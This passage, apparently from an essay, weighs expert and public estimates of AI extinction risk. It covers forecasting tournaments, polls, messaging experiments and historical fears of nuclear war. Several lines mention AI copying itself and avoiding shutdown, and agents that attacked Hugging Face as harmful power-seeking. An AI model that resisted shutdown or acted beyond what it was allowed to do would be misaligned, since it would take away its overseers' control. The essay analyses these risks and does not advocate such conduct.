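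In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. A reader who thinks the two scenarios are about equally likely could take roughly 6% as the panel's view.

Most people would survive most of the catastrophes in the table, so extinction should be less likely than catastrophe. In the tournament, the AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Such figures are easily quoted without saying whose they are. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI only as "near 3 per cent" and leaves out the superforecasters' figure.

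IDM's headline cites an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and thought 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so this result is not as far from the estimates in the table as it sounds. The median expert on FRI's panel also thought harm on that scale likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Before being frightened or comforted by an estimate, a reader should check how many deaths, if any, the predicted event must involve.

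### Eight weeks of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament's organisers hoped participants would reach agreed estimates by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, with teams and prize money to encourage accuracy. The participants did not agree on most of the risks, including AI.

FRI then tried again with fewer people and more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking to each other. The worried group were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

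The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small shifts exaggerate how far the groups persuaded one another. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that people hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

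Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worrier and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

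They found much more support for the idea that the groups disagreed about the longer run. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, surprisingly close to the sceptics' 30%.

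The last explanation was that the two groups started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers started from the fact that many large animals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worriers were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

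This helps explain why the forum reader got nowhere by collecting more arguments. If two groups of capable people understand each other's reasons and still disagree by a factor of more than 150, their disagreement is mostly about how much weight such reasons deserve. A novice has to decide that too, and reading another argument won't settle it for her.

The sceptics heard the full case during their 80 hours and barely changed their minds, which is also some evidence for Trammell's suspicion. The case must persuade the people who seek it out partly because of who they are. But FRI chose these participants because they were sceptical, so their reaction can't show how a neutral person would respond. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are a fairer test, and their estimates also stayed low.

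The 20% estimate isn't the view of AI experts in general either. FRI found the worried participants through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The sceptics were sceptical only relative to that group. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many thought their own estimates worryingly high.

Both groups said that seeing their peers change their minds would be one of the things most likely to change their own by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a respected peer's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but by Goldman's formula, 11 people who influence each other in this way count for less than 11 people who form their opinions separately.

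### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't predict an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. If he is right repeatedly, she can conclude that he knows something she doesn't, without learning any astronomy. Tetlock, the psychologist whose work made superforecasters famous, improved forecasting by making people name a deadline and then waiting to see whether they were right. Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to check, and Harford calls the method "not wholly satisfactory" for that purpose.

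In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines a cognitive island as a field with no test of expertise that a non-expert can apply, and no link to another field that has one. Ethics and the appreciation of art may be examples. A novice who picks a bad guide in such a field may use that guide's advice to pick more bad guides, and grow more confident each time because they all agree. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, though he doesn't think looking for experts in these fields is hopeless.

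No one can directly test whether AI will kill everyone, but people can test experts' work in related fields. Anyone can see whether an engineer's AI system works or check last year's forecasts of AI progress. These tests are useful, but they measure only the skill tested. Someone who can build a powerful system may still be wrong about whether people will control it.

Forecasters have predicted AI progress badly, nearly always by expecting too little. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in 2022 gave only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that had been achieved by 2025, and that experts also underestimated progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent example. In spring 2026, its panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert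 would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

People who underestimated progress should certainly raise their estimates of the danger, and FRI's panel gives an idea of how far. Its estimate for this century is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but even the rapid scenario leaves a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens. Underestimating progress is a mistake about the argument's first premise. It doesn't show that someone is wrong about the danger as a whole, because that also depends on the premises about goals and control, on which nobody has a comparable record.

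The panel's risk survey closed in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the things that would most change their views, so estimates from before the attack may already be too low.

A novice can also look at the track record of AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions. Harford reports that a project Tetlock is involved in has asked such systems how likely AI is to kill about a billion people. They put the chance at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But their record is on questions like who will win an election, and FRI found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions. Nobody knows how well the skill carries over to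 unprecedented events. The project also forecasts smaller disasters, so people will at least be able to check some of its answers.

Some critics think the lack of a track record makes all these numbers worthless. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which its writers reposted in autumn 2026, argues that they are guesses that look like measurements. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for evidence and not be impressed by the figure. One of the writers advises FRI's panel, so this isn't hostility to forecasting. The writers are right that no one has validated a method for estimating the risk of extinction, but this counts against 0.12% as much as against 20%, so it is no reason to assume that the danger is small.

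### Who gains by warning, and who by dismissing

A novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. The distortion needn't be deliberate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of reports on research funded by drug companies.

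AI companies seem to have a financial interest in saying that AI is safe. When one warns that its own product might kill people, the warning therefore seems more believable than a boast would, as when a drug company publishes bad news about its own drug. But an AI company's warning is less clearly against its interest, because it is mostly about future models, and "dangerously powerful" can sound like praise to a customer or an investor. Talk of danger may also bring in regulations that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A warning is better judged by how much money the company gives up in acting on it. Publishing an essay costs very little, but Anthropic presumably lost sales by holding back its Mythos model, a decision that several of FRI's forecasters took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived.

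Coxon had no equity to protect, but he did gain an enormous audience. People who resign in alarm are also a selected group, since a colleague who looked at the same evidence and felt calm would have stayed in her job and received no coverage.

The careers of Hubinger and other safety researchers depend on there being a problem to solve. They probably chose those careers because they were already worried, but the job could still make the belief harder to give up. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more troublesome than an individual's, because outsiders can't spot it by comparing colleagues. Much of the research on this risk has come from people whose funders and friends take it seriously. That is relevant when a novice sees Open Philanthropy's name on both Carlsmith's report and the eight-week study, although the sceptics in that study were free to disagree and did.

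The people who dismiss the danger have interests at least as large. Investors stand to lose a lot if governments slow AI down. Officials who want their country to lead the world in AI have a reason not to dwell on dangers that would mean slowing down. Academics who study the harm AI already does compete for money and attention with people who work on extinction risk. Harford, who writes about forecasting and other subjects, complains that the AI industry distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. He has a point, but that isn't a reason to think the risk from AI is low.

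Experts don't always say what their position would suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, supported the survey, so this finding also deserves less weight.

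An expert's interest in a claim is a reason to give their word less weight, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A surgeon earns money from the operations they recommend, and the patient may still need one. When experts on both sides have something to gain, a novice does better to look for points on which people with opposite interests agree, since by Goldman's formula that kind of agreement is the strongest evidence. The worriers and the sceptics in FRI's study agreed that AI will probably outperform people at most mental work this century, that the long-run dangers are serious, and that a catastrophe by 2100 is possible but not certain.

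### What she can conclude

Goldman's criteria don't settle which side to believe. Some sceptics have excellent records on ordinary questions but have been wrong about AI progress. Among the worried are people who know the technology well, but most of them chose the subject because it worried them. A novice can reasonably lean either way, and the medians from the eight-week study give a rough idea of how much difference her choice makes.

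If she trusts both groups equally, the average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. If she gives the sceptics 80% of the weight, she gets about 4%. She would have to give the sceptics more than 95% of the weight to end up below 1%, or the worriers about 95% to end up above 19%. Some individuals' estimates are far outside this range, such as Soares's, which is above 90%. To agree with them, she would have to trust one person, or a small circle, over nearly everyone else who has studied the question. She doesn't have to choose a single figure. "Somewhere between 1% and 20%" is a reasonable answer for someone in her position, and so is a somewhat wider range, because the estimates date from 2023 and nobody has shown that either group can forecast this kind of event.

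## What AI risk arguments do to the people who meet them

A reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 20% may carry on with her evening or lie awake worrying. Her estimate is some indication of how concerned she is, but it doesn't determine how distressed she feels or whether she can still do her job.

Research on reactions to AI risk has mostly measured concern. Pollsters ask people how worried they are, or how big they think the risk is. Experimenters show people headlines or articles and then ask similar questions. One experiment also included a brief measure of distress, asking people what they felt while they read. Therapists see people in distress, some of whom are impaired, but the ones journalists have quoted give no counts. The evidence on impairment is little more than individual stories like the forum reader's.

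### Four worries at 73%

Four American polls in 2026 reported the same figure, 73%, for different worries about AI. In June, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, as Lange and Rozen reported in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Someone who half-remembers a headline about 73% of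 Americans could think it was about fear of extinction, but only the Quinnipiac figure measures that.

ABC News, whose poll with The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos covered 2,545 adults, did ask about extinction as well, and 33% saw a high risk of it. That looks like less than half of Quinnipiac's figure from about two weeks before. But Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was only "somewhat" concerned. The news site Politico also had a poll done in mid-September, by the research company Public First. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the 2,064 respondents saw at least a moderate risk. (The answers it lists add up to 63%.) The three polls look much more alike with the strong answers separated from the milder ones:

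| What people judged | Strong answers | Milder answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival (September) | 38% "very" concerned | 35% "somewhat" concerned |
| The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (September) | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant" | 26% "moderate" |
| The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (October) | 33% "high" | not in the published report |

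By this count, between 33% and 38% of Americans give a strong answer. Wording or chance could explain the remaining small differences.

The questions still aren't interchangeable. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might be very concerned, because everybody would die, yet not consider 5% a high risk. She would be among the 38% in one poll but not the 33% in another. The word "could" also makes a statement easy to agree with, as it did in the six premises of the AI argument.

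People may also have different disasters in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. So some people concerned about human survival may be thinking of a dictator or a terrorist with a new weapon, which the argument about misaligned goals doesn't cover. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That worry is closer to the argument, but "harm" could mean a hacked hospital as well as the end of humanity.

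### What the trend since 2021 is about

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the longest series of comparable answers. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew changed the wording after 2021, but the rise came between two surveys with the same wording.

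That jump happened while ChatGPT was spreading and while Hinton and others were giving their first widely heard warnings. The warnings may not explain it, because the question was not about extinction or any other particular danger. In those eight months people also read about chatbots that invented facts, students who used them to cheat, and companies that hoped to replace staff.

The question also compares two feelings without measuring how strong either is. Someone who finds AI slightly worrying and not at all exciting counts as more concerned than excited, but someone who is equally terrified and thrilled by it does not, even though the second person may be too worried to sleep.

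Concern about AI among adults under 30 kept rising after 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts it at 42% in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Its headline links the rise to jobs, and 73% of this age group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

Pew's latest survey closed more than two months before Coxon resigned, but other pollsters asked the same questions before and after his warning, and their results barely moved. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, a rise that may be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. Missing the news doesn't explain this, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed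 the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

None of those repeated questions was about extinction, so belief in that risk could have risen without affecting the answers. But the idea was already familiar. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May of that year that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization, close to the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity in the Politico poll three years later. The questions were worded too differently to show that nothing changed, but it would be a mistake to read the polls of September 2026 as evidence that large numbers of people had suddenly changed their minds.

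### Expecting the end and voting on something else

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI off their list.

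The question measures political priority, so the answers don't show that voters are indifferent to AI. Voters can name only two issues, and even one who is very worried about AI may put her rent and her mother's medical bills first. She may also think that no candidate would do anything about AI.

Still, the gap is so wide that many of the 27% probably don't expect extinction the way they expect to owe rent next month. Choosing "likely" has no consequences for a respondent, and it may be her way of telling the pollster that she dislikes AI or distrusts the people who build it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. I am similarly cautious about the 17% in the Politico poll who called the destruction of humanity almost certain. They are far more pessimistic than the typical expert in any survey in the previous section, and if they had all reached that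 view as the forum reader reached hers, about one American adult in six would be questioning whether to save money.

People also worry less about themselves than about society. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey of 403 Americans that the psychology website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. In it, 55% gave one of the two highest ratings of concern to AI's effects on society, and 35% to its effects on their own lives. When each person's two answers were compared, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Most people were presumably thinking of harms that affect some and spare others, like fraud or unemployment. If they had been thinking mainly of extinction, it's hard to see why so many would answer the two questions differently, since an event that killed everyone would also kill them, though an elderly respondent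 might expect to die before it happened.

### One headline, one article, sixteen worries

Polls can't separate the effect of an argument from everything else that shapes opinion. Experimenters can, by deciding at random who reads what.

The largest experiments tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe. Others read headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic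 headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less worried about present problems, which worried them much more throughout.

The press release doesn't give the size of the increase, so the study is better evidence that headlines have some effect than that the effect is large. Because headlines give a conclusion with hardly any reasoning, the experiments are fairly close to what most people saw of Coxon's warning, but they are weak evidence about how someone reacts after listening to Yudkowsky for two hours and failing to find the flaw.

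For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna, who posted a summary on the effective altruism forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. A control group read none of her articles. The other three each read an article saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the last moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high").

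The frightening article raised the ratings most. Of those who read it, 9% chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people instead of six. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". This is a large effect for a single article, although most readers still chose a rating below "extremely high".

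Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect. (Some of the public are also suspicious of real warnings. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who say their technology could kill everyone are trying to make their products look powerful, though about half thought they meant it.) Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article, but support for regulating AI was highest among readers of the hopeful one, apparently because it left them more confident that regulation would work. Psychologists call this confidence efficacy, and they have studied it extensively in research on fear of other dangers.

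Johanna advises readers to treat her results with caution, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. As a commenter pointed out, she also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles may explain part of the results. The change in risk ratings is probably her most reliable finding, since it appeared on every measure of existential risk she used.

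Clearer Thinking's study seems to point the other way. Its participants read about 16 worries, from deepfakes to killer drones, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. Half saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the others also saw a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possibility of "the end of all life on earth". On average, the extra detail raised concern by 0.14 points, which is small enough to be chance. Travis M. concludes that the longer descriptions made no difference.

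That conclusion goes a little too far, because a sample of 400 can easily miss a modest effect. Clearer Thinking's result also doesn't contradict Johanna's. She compared people who had read an article with people who had read none, while Clearer Thinking compared longer warnings with shorter ones. Someone who has just read that AI might surpass humans and reshape civilization may not be much more alarmed by eight short paragraphs of detail. The 0.14 is also an average over all 16 worries, most of which have nothing to do with extinction.

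Clearer Thinking also asked people how concerned they were in general, at the start and again after they had read about all 16 worries. The answers could have shown whether spending an hour or so reading about them leaves people more worried, but Travis M. does not report how the answers changed.

### What the experiments leave out

Nobody can tell from these studies whether reading about AI risk harms anyone. Johanna asked people what they felt while reading, mainly to check that the frightening article frightened them. It did, but that kind of fear can pass within minutes, as it does after a frightening film. Travis M. reports no measure of mood, and the findings the University of Zurich announced are about worries. None of the published results I have described is about sleep, work or how people felt a week later.

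Even with such questions, the smaller experiments would probably have missed the people who react worst. If one reader in a hundred reacts as badly as the forum reader did, a group of 300 would contain about three such people, and their answers would hardly change the group's average. The average effect can therefore be small even when a few people are seriously harmed.

To find them, a researcher would need a very large study lasting several weeks. She would give people a standard anxiety questionnaire before they read the article, just afterwards and a month later, and ask about sleep and missed work each time. She would also need a control group, because many people sleep badly in any month. If 9% of the control group and 10% of the readers slept badly, the article would be responsible for about one bad sleeper in every hundred readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference,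 she would need more than 13,000 people in each group. She would also have to persuade an ethics committee to let her give half the participants an article that might frighten them.

A cheaper method would use the events of September 2026. Researchers could take any survey that already asked people about anxiety or sleep every day and compare the answers from just before 8 September with those from just after. The comparison would be rough, since other things happened that week, but it would measure distress and not only opinions.

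### Who worries more

In June 2023 the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans on their views of AI and on their personality, self-esteem and loneliness. Hedrih (2026) summarises their findings in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. People who were lonelier, or higher in neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often), viewed AI's large-scale effects less favourably. People who were more agreeable, sociable, self-confident or familiar with technology viewed them more favourably.

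These results don't show that fear of AI is a symptom of loneliness or a nervous temperament. Hedrih doesn't say how strong the associations are, and they may be weak. Some of the statements that people rated began with "I worry that", and anyone who worries a lot will tend to agree with such a statement whatever it is about. Loneliness might lead people to expect the worst from AI, or a gloomy view of the future might make people withdraw from their friends. A person's temperament also has no bearing on whether their fear is accurate.

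The data behind Hedrih's headline were nearly three years old when it appeared. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants had disagreed with statements like "I worry that AI will take over the world", yet only a month before the study, Reuters had reported that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization. The two samples differed, and half of Guingrich and Graziano's participants first chatted with a chatbot for at least ten minutes, which may have made them friendlier to AI. But people can also believe that something could happen and truthfully say they don't worry about it.

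Clearer Thinking looked for other differences and found only small ones. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned. Together, the traits it recorded, including age, education, income and politics, accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern. Spirituality was the only trait that correlated noticeably with concern about superintelligence specifically, and the correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation.

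How much people thought they knew about AI made no measurable difference either. This gives a non-specialist no reason to expect that learning more will calm her or frighten her further. But the study compared different people at one moment rather than following anyone as they learned, and only ten participants considered themselves experts.

Political differences were clearer in the autumn of 2026. ABC News reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. A year earlier, Clearer Thinking had found no link between politics and overall concern. Trump had since called warnings about AI a hoax, and his supporters may have followed him, though most of his voters still disagreed with him about the danger. The questions also differed, so the change may be smaller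 than it looks.

### Extinction, jobs and fakes

"AI anxiety" can mean fear of dying, fear of losing a job, or unease at no longer knowing which videos are real. Most figures for AI anxiety combine these, and fear of extinction seems to be the smaller part. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of respondents feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction worried fewer people than any other danger in the published results.

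Clearer Thinking's participants were most concerned about misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments. Jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. The middle ranks are close together and could easily change in another sample, but the lead of the top three over superintelligence is too large to be chance. Participants were still more than "somewhat" concerned about superintelligence on average.

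These fears call for different responses. Someone afraid of losing her job can look at her employer's plans, retrain, or save money, but savings won't protect her from extinction. Someone afraid of deepfakes can ring her son before sending money to a voice that sounds like his. When a poll or an article lumps the three fears together, readers can't tell how many people need each kind of help.

However, the fears are partly linked within one person. In Clearer Thinking's data, people who were more worried about one thing tended to be more worried about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single general tendency accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Worry about AI may be partly a general tendency to worry about whichever danger comes up. The forum reader's worry moved from her job to her death within a few media appearances.

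### What therapists hear

Shortly after Coxon resigned, Infobae, an Argentine news site, relayed a Washington Post report about "AI anxiety" in therapists' offices. Its article opened by saying that the data confirmed the phenomenon. The data were Pew's finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Pew didn't ask whether anybody was anxious enough to need a therapist, and a person can be in that 52% because she finds her bank's chatbot annoying.

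The therapists mostly described fears other than extinction. Vaile Wright, of the American Psychological Association, spoke about people who would lose their sense of purpose along with their job. Thea Gallagher, a clinical psychologist at New York University, mentioned the fear of being fooled or defrauded by fakes. Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, talked about "a form of existential terror", but her fear came from learning that a company could copy her face and voice so well that even she might be fooled. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's annual report on AI, said that most distress about AI is about things more immediate than superintelligence. She is well placed to follow the subject, but she isn't a clinician and gave no figures.

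Others see something closer to the forum reader's fear. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who told The New York Times that she now regularly talked about AI at work. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry brought up AI too. Mark Wilkes, another therapist, calls the feeling "techistential dread", a dizzy uncertainty about whether new technology will help people or threaten them. The Week adds that people with an anxiety disorder may feel the distress more intensely, which is plausible and fits the forum reader's description of herself.

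Reports like these are good evidence that some people suffer over AI, but they can't show how many. Suppose five of a therapist's 25 clients talk about AI, and other therapists in her town see the same share. If 500 of the town's 10,000 adults are in therapy, about 100 of them bring it up. That is 1% of the town if nobody outside therapy is troubled by AI, and 20% if people outside therapy are troubled just as often. The therapist can't tell which figure is closer, because she only sees her clients. News coverage is selective too, since a reporter writing about AI anxiety will call therapists who have seen it, and one would expect to find the most anxiety in San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

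Therapists can't easily tell what causes the distress either. A man with an anxiety disorder might have talked about the virus in 2020, nuclear war in 2022 and AI in 2026. Without AI, he might still be in therapy, worrying about something else. A therapist who counted mentions of AI would see a steep rise, even if her clients were no more anxious overall. To find out whether AI had made them worse, she would have to know how distressed they would have been without it.

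Some clients mention AI in therapy for reasons other than fear of it. Lauren Hayes, a clinical psychologist in Washington state, told Lange and Rozen that a few of her clients had been consulting AI between sessions for help with their anxiety.

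## What fear of nuclear war, climate change and illness shows

Nobody seems to have followed people for months or years after they first heard that AI might kill them, but researchers have had longer to study older threats. They have checked how teenagers who feared nuclear war were doing five years later, and whether people cope better with bad news than with no news. They have also tested whether frightening people makes them act.

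### Finnish teenagers and the bomb

In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, pupils at ten Finnish schools filled in a questionnaire. One question was how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) report how some of these pupils were doing in 1995. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such fear was healthy or unhealthy, but they had only compared people at a single point in time.

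Of the 1,493 pupils who answered, 47% agreed to a follow-up, and 92% of those replied. The researchers excluded anyone who had used mental health services by the end of 1991, which left 626 people. They used a standard questionnaire about recent strain, sleeplessness, low mood and similar problems, and treated a score of five or more as a sign of a common mental disorder. The share reaching that score was 24% among those who had not feared nuclear war at all, 32% among those who had feared it less than once a week, and 42% among those who had feared it at least weekly. After allowing for anxious temperament and immature ways of coping, the odds of reaching it were still about twice as high in the weekly group as among those who reported no fear.

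Poikolainen and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the fear made some of the pupils ill, but they also say that frequent fear may just be an early sign of an underlying vulnerability. Temperament predicted later trouble better than fear of war did. Five years later, 51% of the pupils with the highest general anxiety scores reached the threshold, compared with 13% of those with the lowest. The pupils also didn't take the mental health questionnaire at the start, so some of the frequent worriers may already have been struggling without having asked for help.

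By 1995 the Cold War was over. If the fear itself caused the damage, one might expect some of it to fade with the threat, although harm done at 17 can outlast its cause. Even among the pupils who had feared nuclear war every week, 58% were below the threshold five years later.

The fear came back in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults that March and found that those who feared nuclear war more were more likely to have probable depression. But a one-off survey can't show whether the fear or the depression came first, and depressed people may well be more fearful in general.

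### The night after "The Day After"

In November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Between 80 and 100 million people watched it. Psychiatrists and paediatricians had warned that it might cause psychological harm, and the federal emergency agency added staff.

Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured the mood of 37 viewers just before and after the film. Their average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale that runs from 20 to 80. Three days later, the viewers who sent back a final questionnaire were about as calm as they had been at the start. But only 19 did, and the film may have upset the others more. One man had already left the study after writing "drained" on his form. The study also had no control group, and a third of the viewers were active in groups that campaigned to raise awareness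 of nuclear war.

Some of the rise was probably the ordinary effect of watching something horrible. *The Day After* raised men's anxiety by 11 points, and in an earlier experiment a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised it by 14.

Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986), in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, telephoned a random sample of parents the night after the film aired. The film had not been very upsetting overall, but it had upset older children more than younger ones. The researchers had expected this, because younger children react more to what they see and older ones more to what it means. The AI argument has hardly any images, so any fear it causes must come mostly from understanding it.

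Two larger studies seem to contradict each other. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and looked at how many people contacted counselling services, Congress and anti-nuclear groups. They found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or start a new movement against the weapons. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found a substantial effect. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one, yet more of them intended to act.

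The two studies mostly measured different things. A person can feel much worse about nuclear war without changing her mind about defence policy. The September 2026 polls mainly measured opinions, so they could have missed a similar change in how people felt about AI.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. The two researchers thought the publicity around it was partly responsible. The news may have contributed too, since the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't isolate the film's effect, because people chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis that found no effect of seeing the film, reports that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it.

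### Worry about the climate

The best-known survey of distress about climate change is by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, who questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021. According to *Hope and Fear*, a study of teenagers in California, 59% of those surveyed by Hickman's team were very or extremely worried and 75% found the future frightening. About 45% believed their feelings about climate change were harming their daily lives.

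That last figure is alarming but hard to interpret. It includes anyone who blamed the climate for some trouble in their life, and a student who sleeps badly before exams may blame the climate if the survey is about it. It also combines people who occasionally lose an hour's sleep with people who have stopped going to school. Hickman and colleagues had no comparison group and questioned everyone only once. They did find that people who thought their government was responding badly tended to be more distressed, as *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action* notes. The government's response might have caused some of that distress, but distress might also have made people judge the response more harshly.

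A lot of worry evidently does no such harm. *Hope and Fear* also cites a 2023 survey of young American adults, in which 85% were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it were damaging their daily lives. So nearly half of the sample must have been worried without reporting any damage.

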